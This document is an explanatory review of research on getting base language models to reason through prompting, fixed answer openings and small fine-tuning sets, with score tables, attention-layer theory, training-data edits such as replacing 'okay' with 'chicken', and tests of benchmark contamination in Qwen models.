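In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a handful of examples could make the Qwen2.5-32B base model reason at length, try different approaches and check its own work. They tested it on 256 problems with numerical answers from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of two high-school competitions, AIME and HMMT.

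The examples came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that already reasoned in this way. It wrote 512 solutions to each of 50 other competition problems, and Du and colleagues kept one correct solution per problem. They used 20 of these solutions both in the prompt and for fine-tuning. The table gives the results in per cent, based on 64 answers per problem with the same sampling settings throughout.

| Model and method | Pass@1 | Majority vote of 64 |
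|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base, 20 solutions in the prompt | 5.38 | 13.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 20 solutions in the prompt | 9.62 | 13.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B base, fine-tuned on the 20 solutions | 17.10 | 27.73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B base, fine-tuned on 50 such solutions | 19.29 | 33.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 11.72 | 16.14 |

Fine-tuning on twenty solutions gave about three times the pass@1 score of the prompt. It also put the 32-billion-parameter model ahead of a mathematics model more than twice its size. The difference of almost 12 points between prompting and fine-tuning is much too large to be due to chance on 256 problems. (Oddly, 5.38 is also the fine-tuned model's lead over the 72-billion-parameter model, in points. That may be a coincidence or a copying slip, but the prompted model's majority-vote score is low as well.)

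The 20 solutions probably taught the model little new mathematics. Du and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 50 solutions that reached wrong answers, and it scored 21.2 per cent, slightly more than with 50 correct ones. Removing common phrases such as "but wait" made little difference. Du and colleagues think the general structure of the solutions matters most, because it switches the model to a more exploratory way of working.

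But training didn't work with every kind of example. Experienced competition solvers wrote detailed solutions to the same 50 problems and revised them three times, but the model scored only between 3.9 and 5.5 per cent after fine-tuning on any version, about the same as with the prompt. Du and colleagues suspect that differences in style between the writers made it harder for the model to learn a stable pattern.

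Fine-tuning on the reasoning model's solutions also did not have the same effect on smaller base models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still scored below the 72-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored only slightly above it. The larger base model may already have had abilities that the smaller ones lacked.

### Was the prompt given a fair test?

Both methods used the same examples, but prompting was still at a disadvantage. The solutions averaged between 3,400 and 3,800 tokens, so a prompt with 20 of them has roughly 70,000 tokens before the question. The model might have had trouble using such a long input. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the fine-tuned model needs only the question.

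Training also gave the examples more chances to have an effect. Du and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 steps, with all the examples in each step, so the model processed every solution 50 times. They tried five combinations of learning rate and number of steps, and chose the one that scored best on the same competition problems they used as the test. With 50 examples, a learning rate ten times higher reduced the score from 19.3 to 6.5 per cent, and one ten times lower reduced it to 8.5. At either of those rates, training was hardly better than the prompt, for which they report only one configuration.

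Du and colleagues don't give a score for the base model without examples. The twenty solutions may have raised its score, lowered it or made no difference, so readers can't calculate a recovery rate. The prompted Instruct model has the same problem. Its 9.62 per cent could be an improvement or a loss, since Zhao and colleagues found that adding URIAL to a tuned Mistral model slightly lowered its score.

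A fairer test would start with the question alone, in a format that suits the base model, and then add one, two, four and eight solutions before trying twenty. Some of those solutions should be short, so that prompts with more examples aren't always longer. The test would also give the prompt as many trials on practice problems as the training settings get. It would help to know how many answers hit the length limit or contained no readable result, because either problem alone could explain a score of 5 per cent.

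Such a test could still favour training, but the existing result shows only that one very long prompt did badly, and a different prompt might have done well.

### What a prompt can change inside the network

There is also a theoretical reason why a prompt might do less than training. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) analyses how a prefix affects an attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text. A prefix is anything placed before the rest of the input. It can be ordinary text or vectors that researchers optimise directly, which give more control than text does.

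For each position i, an attention layer computes a score s_ij for every position j it can use. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the vectors v_j that it has computed from those positions:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir),

t_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.

Here t_i is the output at position i. Now add one prefix token with score s_i0 and vector v_0. It receives the weight

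a_i = exp(s_i0) / (exp(s_i0) + Σ_r exp(s_ir)).

The scores of the other tokens haven't changed. Only the denominator has grown, so every other weight shrinks by the same factor:

A′_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij,

t′_i = a_i v_0 + (1 − a_i) t_i.

If three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half the attention, their new weights are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much attention as the second. The prefix has moved the layer's output towards v_0, but it can't make the layer give the second word more attention than the first. A longer prefix adds more vectors and so can move the output in more directions, but the ratios among the other tokens stay fixed. Fine-tuning can change those ratios because it can change the attention scores.

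Petrov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Its attention goes to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but an optimised prefix did not, because the model kept attending to the small numbers. They conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills from pretraining, but can't teach a completely new task that needs a different attention pattern.

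The formula also shows how a very long prompt could reduce the attention given to the question, because the examples and the question share a fixed total. If a layer gave every token the same score, a 200-token question after 70,000 tokens of examples would receive about 0.3 per cent of the attention. Real attention is far more selective, so this isn't an estimate for Qwen2.5-32B.

The result assumes that the layer's inputs at the other positions stay the same. This holds for the first layer but not for later ones, because their inputs include the changes that the prefix has already made. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also notes that the fixed ratios apply only within one layer. In experiments on language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes did change attention patterns significantly, and that longer prefixes changed them more.

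Later theory weakens the limit further. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, returned to the question of whether a prefix can change a model's behaviour arbitrarily. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), the right prefix can in principle make a suitable frozen model approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, if the model's depth grows in proportion to the sequence length. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that with the right prefix, even one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a very broad class of smooth functions.

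These proofs use optimised vectors, but a person writing a prompt has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, but a one-token text prompt can select at most V of them. For a vocabulary of three, that is at most 3 out of 27. Longer prompts allow more choices, but nothing guarantees that any of them produces the desired behaviour.

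Even optimised vectors have limits in models that have already been trained. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to predict tosses of coins with randomly chosen biases. No prefix could adapt it perfectly to a task with only two possible coins, whereas changing the weights gave more flexibility. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that an optimised prefix can't make a one-layer model learn a particular small dataset.

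None of this shows why the twenty solutions worked so much better as training data. Qwen2.5-32B has many layers, so the fixed ratios don't rule out a successful prompt. If the base model already had the necessary mathematical skills, as the training on wrong solutions suggests, a prefix could bring them out, by Petrov and colleagues' own account. The prompt may have been too long or badly chosen, especially since a fixed opening of two tokens raised another base model, Olmo 3, to the level of its RL-trained counterpart on an easier test.

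## Fixing only the first words of the answer

The strongest result for input-only methods comes from supplying the first one or two tokens of the answer. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that two base models given such an opening matched their RL-trained counterparts on MATH-500. The method has closed less of the gap on harder competition problems when the counterpart had more demanding training, and it leaves Olmo 3's base model well behind the versions that went through several stages of post-training.

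A fixed opening helps to separate two possible causes of a base model's low score. The model may rarely begin its answers well, or it may continue badly even after a good beginning. In Wang and colleagues' factorisation, the first problem concerns p(c | x) and the second concerns p(y | x, c). Supplying the opening c removes only the first problem. If the base model then scores as well as its RL-trained counterpart, it was already able to continue well enough and mostly lacked the right beginning.

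### Finding an opening without an answer key

Trying many openings on the test itself and keeping the best would inflate the result. Wang and colleagues instead searched on practice problems from the MATH training set, and they did not use the correct answers:

1. They listed openings of up to two tokens that the base model was already fairly likely to write. For this they used beam search, which extends many candidate texts one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones. They averaged the probabilities over 100 problems and kept the top 20 openings.
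2. They had the model continue from each opening 16 times on each of 30 problems, or 9,600 answers in all.
3. They discarded any opening that left many more answers missing than usual, though in the main runs none did.
4. They chose the opening after which the 16 answers to a problem agreed most.

They measured agreement by entropy,

H = − Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the 16 answers that equal a, and missing answers count as one more category. Suppose that after one opening, 12 answers to the music problem are 1,251 and four are 556. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and H is 0.81 bits. After another opening, four answers are 1,251, four are 556, four are 1,002 and four are missing, so H is 2 bits. The search prefers the first opening.

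If all 16 answers were 556, H would be zero, the best possible value, even though every answer would be wrong. The method therefore depends on wrong answers being more scattered than right ones, which is usually a reasonable assumption, but not always. For Olmo-3-7B, an opening that ended in the word "Problem" ranked fifth of the 20 on agreement but solved only 6.3 per cent of MATH-500.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search chose a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", which lowered the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. The full stop and blank line are one token, and the model often adds a full stop because the prompt's last sentence lacks one. For Qwen3-14B, the search chose "Alright" and a comma. Each model then used the same opening for every problem in every test.

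As a check, Wang and colleagues tested 500 two-token openings for Olmo on MATH-500. The best scored 78.4 per cent. The opening the search had picked ranked eighth in that run, with 77.3 per cent, so using the answer key to choose the opening would have raised the score by about a point.

Wang and colleagues also adapted GEPA, the prompt-search method, to write openings, giving it correct answers and help from GPT-4.1 mini. For Olmo it produced a short sentence about analysing the problem carefully, with which the model scored 67.0 per cent on MATH-500. For Qwen3-14B it produced 64 tokens of advice on method, with which the model scored 79.3 per cent. Both results beat the plain base model but not the two-token openings. The team ran GEPA only once per model, so a longer search might have found better openings.

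### The scores

The table shows pass@1 as a percentage, based on 32 answers per problem, each limited to 31,744 tokens. OlympiadBench here is a set of 300 competition problems, and HumanEval has 164 programming tasks.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B, plain | With opening | RL-trained | Qwen3-14B, plain | With opening | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
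| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

For Qwen3-14B, fixing the opening closes nearly the whole gap on every mathematics test but lowers the programming score. For Olmo, the share of the gap it closes falls as the tests get harder, from 109 per cent on MATH-500 to 81 per cent on AMC 2023, 70 per cent on OlympiadBench and 49 per cent on AIME 2024. Olmo's GSM8K row is best ignored, because its RL-trained counterpart, RL-Zero, scores lower there than on the much harder MATH-500. RL-Zero still solves 97 per cent of the GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its low score is probably due to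 the form of its answers.

Adding the same opening to RL-Zero's answers hardly changes its scores when the model is given the prompt used in its training (75.3 instead of 75.0 on MATH-500). So, unlike some comparisons of this kind, this one does not leave the tuned model without a prompt that would help it.

Solved examples did not have the same effect as the opening. With four worked solutions in the prompt, the Olmo base model scored 38.8 per cent on MATH-500, slightly less than with none. Adding the opening after those examples raised its score to 67.5. The same change raised Qwen3-14B's score from 52.3 to 83.0. For these models, a standard few-shot score is a poor estimate of what prompting can achieve.

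### What the opening changes

Olmo's plain score is low partly because of how its answers begin. The prompt, which the Olmo team wrote for training RL-Zero, includes an instruction to put the result on a line that starts with "Answer:". In 2,000 answers without a fixed opening, 56 per cent began with a single line break, and only a quarter of those were correct. After the single line break, the model often immediately wrote "Answer" and a number, or "Problem" and a restatement of the task. Another 29 per cent began with a blank line, and 72 per cent of those were correct. After a blank line, the model nearly always wrote "Okay" and started working through the problem.

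Among problems that had produced both kinds of answer, Wang and colleagues found that answers beginning with a blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often. This suggests that the gap does not arise only because easier problems tend to produce better beginnings. When forced to begin with just the blank line, the model scored 76.6 per cent, almost as much as with the full opening, and with just "Okay" it scored 74.9 per cent. With each of five pairs of random tokens, it scored between 27 and 42 per cent, no better than without a forced opening.

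Two comparisons suggest that the gain does not come mainly from longer answers, although the opening raises their average length from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, which allows more computation. Some other openings led to answers about twice as long as those after "Okay" but scored below the plain base model. Wang and colleagues also cut all the answers off at various lengths and graded what remained. With the opening, the base model was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up, and it reached RL-Zero's accuracy at about half of RL-Zero's token limit.

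The averages also overstate the typical length. About 16 per cent of the answers with the opening ran until they hit the limit, and these contribute about 5,000 tokens to the 6,700-token average. The answers that finished must have averaged roughly 1,900 tokens, compared with about 1,100 without the opening.

The opening mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and added few new ones. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Olmo base model solved 94.0 per cent of MATH-500 at least once without the opening and 95.4 per cent with it. Without the opening, the model needed a majority vote over nine answers, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match the accuracy of a single answer with it.

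### Reinforcement learning favours the same openings

Wang and colleagues then trained both base models by reinforcement learning on MATH, without forcing any opening. The probability that Olmo would begin with the blank line and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability that Qwen3-14B would begin with "Alright" rose from 0.04 to 0.58. They also gave the base model and the RL-trained model the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and were close after that.

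On MATH-500, the score depended mostly on which model wrote the opening. The Olmo base model scored 77.7 per cent when it continued an opening from the RL-trained model, slightly more than the RL-trained model alone (75.1). The RL-trained model scored 43.7 when it continued an opening from the base model, hardly more than the base model alone (41.7). On this test, reinforcement learning seems to have improved the first factor, p(c | x), and left the second almost unchanged.

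Giving both Olmo models the same fixed opening does not remove RL-Zero's lead on harder problems. Any difference between their scores must then come from how they continue the answer. The base model is 3 points ahead on MATH-500, but on AIME 2024 RL-Zero scores 34.4 per cent and the base model 23.3. RL-Zero also leads by 6 points on AIME 2025, 10 on AMC 2023 and 6 on OlympiadBench. The two AIME sets and AMC are small, but RL-Zero leads on all four harder tests. It evidently learned something about continuing an answer that no choice of first words supplies, and the benefit appears only on difficult problems.

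RL-Zero's AIME scores during training fit this reading. Ettinger and colleagues report that the scores rose sharply in the first couple of hundred steps and then slowly but steadily. Early training may largely have taught the model how to begin its answers, and a fixed opening can replace that part of the training.

### Models for which no opening worked

Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. With the Olmo prompt, it scored 0.5 per cent on MATH-500, and the grading program could not read a result in 94 per cent of its answers. Starting the answer with the blank line and "Okay" raised the score only to 2.0 per cent. With four solved examples, the model scored 18.7 per cent, and adding any of the openings they tried lowered that score.

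The search failed on Llama because the opening with the lowest entropy was the token that ends a text. All sixteen answers were then missing, which the search counted as perfect agreement. The safeguard discards an opening only if its share of missing answers is more than 10 points above normal, which was impossible here because the normal share was already 94%. An effective opening for Llama may exist, but this method is unlikely to find it.

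Qwen2.5-Math-7B had little to gain for a different reason. It already works through problems without help, scoring 63.3 per cent, and the best openings added only 2 or 3 points. Starting with "Okay" lowered the score by 3 points. An opening seems to help most when a model can produce good solutions but often writes something else instead.

### "Alright" on 120 AIME problems

A second study from October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used a smaller model and harder problems. The researchers (this is not the Zhang of the Meta Prompting paper) tested Qwen3-4B-Base and their own RL-trained counterpart on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They sampled 16 answers per problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens each.

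Researchers saw that their RL-trained model usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", so they made the base model begin its answers with "Alright". Scores are in per cent.

| How the answers were produced | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |
| Plain base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright, I" | 11.61 | 35.00 |
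| Base model with tokens borrowed from the RL-trained model | 18.44 | 43.33 |

Starting the answer with "Alright" recovers 3.23 of the 9.32 points gained through reinforcement learning, or 35 per cent. That is about 62 more correct answers out of 1,920. The estimate is rough, because the base model's score on these problems ranged from about 8.2 to 10.3 per cent in repeated runs, and adding "I" to the opening halved the gain. Even so, the gain would have to be almost three times as large to match reinforcement learning.

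### Borrowing one token in 25

To find where the rest of the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues let the RL-trained model choose some of the tokens. At each step, the procedure compares the two models' most likely next tokens given the same text. If these match, the base model samples the next token as usual; otherwise, the procedure uses the RL-trained model's most likely token. Both models then continue from the extended text.

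The two models differed at about 4 per cent of positions, or about 250 tokens in a typical answer. Using the tuned model's tokens at only those positions raised the base model's score to 18.44 per cent and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from tuning (95 per cent interval: 77 to 109). Every answer began with "Alright", but the later tokens added 5.2 points to the gain from that word alone. Most of the gain on these problems therefore came after the opening.

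Zhang and colleagues tested whether it was enough to stop sampling at the uncertain positions. They kept "Alright" and the same rule for finding disagreements, but used the base model's most likely token at each disagreement. That gave 14.74 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore depended on which token the RL-trained model chose.

One AIME problem illustrates what such a token can do. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation whose solutions fall into two families. The base model failed all 16 times. In one of the mixed answers, the model counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model would have started a new heading next, but the RL-trained model produced "Wait" instead. The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap, found that both families contain the pair (0, 0), and reached the correct answer, 117.

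A prompt cannot easily imitate this. Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" wherever the base model began a new heading after a formula, and the score fell from 10.00 to 4.48 per cent. The word interrupted sound reasoning at least as often as it helped catch mistakes. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording, such as a different noun or number, and depended on what the answer had said so far.

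The experiment helps locate the gain, but it isn't an input-only method, because it changes how the base model's tokens are chosen and intervenes differently on every problem. It also needs the RL-trained model at every step, so anyone who could use it could just run that model instead. Borrowing 4 per cent of the tokens doesn't mean the base model was already 96 per cent of the way to matching the RL-trained model, since each borrowed token changes everything that follows. The mixed answers averaged 6,200 tokens, nearly as long as the RL-trained model's and almost twice as long as the base model's.

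Borrowing tokens had one advantage over the RL-trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems at least once, against 61.4 for the RL-trained model and 61.6 for the base model. Its lead over the RL-trained model is probably real (the interval runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with odds that gave about the same pass@1 as the mixture, solved only 61.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think the mixture does well because it keeps more of the base model's variety. The comparison doesn't account for computing time, and each attempt with the mixture requires running two models.

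### Why the results differ

An opening recovered everything in one study and a third in the other, but the studies differ in at least five ways.

Difficulty is clearly part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The Olmo opening recovered all of the gap on MATH-500 and only about half on AIME 2024. But on AIME 2024, the opening also put Qwen3-14B 3 points ahead of its RL-trained counterpart, and Olmo-3-32B with its opening scored 42.8 per cent, compared with about 42 for its counterpart.

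In both of those cases, the counterpart had relatively light training. Wang and colleagues trained both counterparts on the 7,500 MATH problems, with answers of at most 4,096 tokens. The Olmo team trained RL-Zero on 13,300 problems, after removing those that the base model always solved, and allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also used harder problems than MATH, and sampled about three times as many answers as Wang and colleagues. On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues' version of Qwen3-4B scored 84.4 per cent, and Wang and colleagues' version scored 75.4. An opening that matched the weaker version would therefore still score 9 points below the stronger one. The training recipe probably matters at least as much as the difficulty of the test.

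Model size may also contribute. With Wang and colleagues' training in both cases, the opening recovered 99 per cent of the MATH-500 gap for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 81 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and their openings differed.

The base model's scores without a fixed opening also differed. Zhang and colleagues put the question in a chat template, and their Qwen3-4B base model scored 71.1 per cent on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues used plain text and measured 54.9 per cent, or 71.5 with an opening. The template may already have provided much of the benefit of an opening, leaving less for "Alright" to add. "Alright" may also not have been the best choice. Zhang and colleagues took it from the RL-trained model, whereas the search by agreement picked "To determine" for Qwen3-4B in plain text, and nobody has run that search with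 the chat template.

The token limit looks like the least important difference. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, and Wang and colleagues allowed almost four times as many. The lower limit could have cut off some correct solutions. But in the Olmo tests, the base model with its opening needed fewer tokens than RL-Zero to reach the same accuracy, so a low limit should, if anything, have favoured the opening. On AIME 2024, the Olmo opening recovered only half of the gap even with the high limit.

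### Compared with models that had several stages of training

RL-Zero is the weakest of Olmo 3's tuned versions. Wang and colleagues also ran Instruct and Think on MATH-500 with the same settings, which removes the earlier comparison's mismatch between laboratories. The AIME scores below for Instruct and Think come from Ettinger and colleagues, who used the same sampling temperature and nearly the same token limit. With the first words of its answer fixed, the base model scores 77.9 on MATH-500 and 23.3 on AIME 2024.

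| Tuned version of Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | Share recovered | AIME 2024 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero | 75.0 | 109% | 35.2 | 49% |
| Instruct | 92.1 | 72% | 44.3 | 35% |
| Think | 96.5 | 66% | 71.6 | 19% |

With one base model and one opening, fixing two tokens recovers between a fifth of the gap and all of it. The low figures are for the models people would actually use.

Those models learned from much more than rewards for correct answers. Think's supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples, including long reasoning traces written by two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's training started from the model that stage produced. An opening can only make the base model continue in a style it has already learned, so this method unsurprisingly falls short, although no experiment has separated the effect of those traces from that of the later stages.

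For Qwen3-14B, the gap between the base model and Alibaba's tuned version is smaller. The base model scores 86.6 per cent on MATH-500 with answers that begin with "Alright", and the tuned model scores 87.3 per cent when it answers directly. Beginning the tuned model's direct answers with a blank line and "Okay" also raises its score, to 93.5 per cent, and roughly doubles the length of the answers. In thinking mode the tuned model scores 96.8 per cent, and an opening makes no difference.

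On both MATH and AIME 2024, Olmo's base model with its opening scores higher than Instruct did after supervised fine-tuning and almost level with Instruct after preference tuning. Reinforcement learning then raised Instruct's scores well above that level. None of the 500 openings that Wang and colleagues tried on MATH-500 raised the base model's score above 78.4.

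## Where the prompted ability comes from: evidence from training data

An opening such as "Okay" raises a base model's score because, in the model's training text, the word usually comes before a certain kind of writing. Wang and colleagues tested this by editing the training text, which let them give "chicken" the same effect and remove it from "Okay". Training data also affect what the scores mean, because some base models that respond well to prompting have trained on questions with answers, and Qwen models appear to have seen many of the test problems.

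### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

Olmo 3's mid-training data include synthetic reasoning traces, which other models wrote. Of the 148,607 traces that Wang and colleagues counted, 83 per cent begin with "Okay". That alone doesn't prove that the traces gave the word its effect, so they went back to the 7-billion-parameter model as it stood after pretraining and repeated mid-training on three versions of the same 10-billion-token dataset:

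- the original text;
- a renamed version, with "chicken" in place of "okay" everywhere;
- a redirected version, which keeps "chicken" and also changes the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents.

All three runs used the same starting weights, training recipe, data order and random seed, so the edits were the only planned difference. The table gives MATH-500 scores in per cent when the answer begins with a blank line followed by the word shown.

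| First word | Original text | Renamed | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Hmm | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

One test problem asks for the factors of an algebraic expression. After training on the original text, the model continued "Chicken" with an invented problem about boxes of chicken nuggets. After training on the renamed text, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still described a chicken as a bird in ordinary sentences, but it sometimes used the word in the new way outside of problems too. For example, it continued a story that read "Dinner was almost ready. Chicken" with ", I'm going to go get my coat."

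"Okay" kept its effect after the renaming, probably because it already raised accuracy at the end of pretraining. But the probability that the model would write "Okay" on its own after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. The edit nearly eliminated p(c | x) for that opening but left p(y | x, c) largely intact.

In the redirected version, "Okay" led the model to write a new question. On the factoring problem, it wrote a question about the first step in solving an unrelated equation, and answered that instead. With the same weights, the model solved 40.1 per cent of the test after "Chicken", so it could still do mathematics.

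A word can work even if few traces begin with it, as the "Hmm" row shows. Only 13 of the 148,607 traces begin with "Hmm", yet it worked about as well as "Okay". Even before mid-training, the model tended to follow "Hmm" with an expression of uncertainty, so it had presumably learned from ordinary text that the word introduces someone thinking.

### How far the result extends

The scores are low because 10 billion tokens is a tenth of Olmo's normal mid-training. When Wang and colleagues repeated the renaming on the full 100 billion tokens, the edited model scored 76.9 per cent with "Chicken" and 75.1 per cent with "Okay". The unedited model scored 18.2 per cent with "Chicken" at the same stage. They did not report a full-length run of the redirected version.

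The pattern also held for other words and another model. Changing "alright" to "duck" raised the score after "Duck" from 4.6 to 35.3 per cent. In SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, reasoning traces made up only 0.55 per cent of the training tokens. Changing "Okay" to "Chicken" at about 1,500 places in those traces raised the "Chicken" score from 1.1 to 11.7 per cent. When traces made up 10 per cent of the tokens, changing the word raised the score from 1.4 to 25.8 per cent.

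SmolLM3 also learned where a word occurs. In the runs with more traces, after the redirecting edit, "Okay" scored 2.4 per cent when it followed a blank line and 25.0 per cent when it followed the marker that opens a reasoning trace.

The renaming also raised Olmo's score with no word supplied from 13.8 to 23.3 per cent, and the model began more of its answers with a solution. Wang and colleagues do not fully explain this side effect. The general improvement can't account for most of the change in the score with "Chicken", which went from 11 points below the score with no word to 14 points above it. The team appears to have trained each version only once, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

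Both model families were trained on synthetic reasoning traces, in which a few openings recur thousands of times. Wang and colleagues warn that openings may have unusually strong effects in models trained this way. They also suggest that a lack of similar data could explain why no opening worked for Llama-3.1-8B, but they did not test this by retraining Llama.

### "Think duck duck goose"

A similar edit worked with an instruction. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10-billion-token dataset and retrained Olmo. They then began the prompt with either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose", without supplying any of the answer.

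| Training text | Test | "Think step by step" | "Think duck duck goose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | MATH-500 | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| Edited | MATH-500 | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Original | GSM8K | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Edited | GSM8K | 16.0 | 18.8 |

After the edit, the nonsense phrase worked about as well as the usual one. Much of the effect of Kojima's "Let's think step by step" may therefore come from the worked solutions that appear with such phrases in training text.

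The experiment is weaker evidence than the one on openings, because all the scores are low. Even the unedited model scored only 6 points higher on MATH-500 with the real instruction than with the nonsense. The experiment also doesn't show that meaning is irrelevant, because a model can learn to treat two phrases as synonyms if one replaces the other everywhere.

### Similarity to training documents

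Wang and colleagues also looked for these associations inside the network. At each position in a text, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers collected 48,496 hidden states from eight groups of training documents, including reasoning traces, explanatory mathematics and web pages. They then took hidden states from points throughout the model's answers, found the ten most similar states in the collection for each one, and counted how many came from each group.

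"Okay" made the answers more like reasoning traces, "To" made them more like explanatory mathematics, and "Answer" made them more like short question-and-answer documents. The renaming edit raised reasoning traces from 36 to 79 per cent of the "Chicken" neighbours, about the same share as for "Okay".

How long the effect lasts depends on where the word is inserted. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, the similarity to reasoning traces persisted for at least 128 tokens, and accuracy was 69 to 71 per cent. When they inserted it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth, the similarity soon faded and accuracy was 23 to 30 per cent, below the 38 per cent without any insertion, so the word can evidently disrupt an answer already under way.

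However, similarity doesn't guarantee a good answer. The opening "Problem" moved the hidden states towards documents about how to approach problems, but the model still got most answers wrong. In one example, it listed the right steps but never carried them out. The comparison also shows only a correlation, so the evidence that training text causes the effect comes from the edits.

### Question-and-answer text in a "base" model

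Some of the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data came from QwQ and Gemini, which are tuned models. Olmo 3 Base has had no post-training, but it was trained to predict the output of models that have. An opening such as "Okay" that brings out this style therefore draws on material that developers might otherwise have used for supervised fine-tuning. The traces aren't the whole explanation, because "Okay" already helped before mid-training, though its advantage grew during that stage.

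Qwen2.5-Math may have gone further in this direction. Alibaba used question-and-answer pairs from its chat models' data in pretraining, and Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that it joined each question and answer into one continuous text. With q for the question and o for the answer, training on the joined text raises

log p(q, o) = log p(q) + log p(o | q).

Supervised fine-tuning raises only the second term, because only the response tokens count towards the loss. Pretraining on joined pairs would therefore include the instruction-tuning objective, which would explain why the Qwen2.5 models did so well without a template. Liu, Chen and colleagues call such base models "SFT-like". They inferred this from the models' behaviour and Alibaba's description of the data, not from the training text.

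If they are right, calling Qwen2.5-Math "untuned" is accurate about its stage of training but misleading about what it had learned, because part of the difference between a base model and a tuned one would already be gone before anyone wrote a prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3-Base, which answered least often without a template, as nearly a pure base model. A prompt that closed the gap for such a model would be stronger evidence for prompting than one that closed it for Qwen2.5-Math.

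### Completing test problems from memory

Training on joined text also raises log p(q), the log probability of the question. If the training data include test questions, the model may learn to recite them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models only the first part of a problem. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words exactly, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed the prompt as a different problem.

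The table shows how often each base model, given the first 60 per cent of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. The models always picked the most likely next token.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 48.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
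| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The most likely explanation for these results is that the older tests were in Qwen's training data. Skill at mathematics can't easily explain them. If Qwen were guessing how competition problems usually end, it should sometimes succeed on AIME 2025 too.

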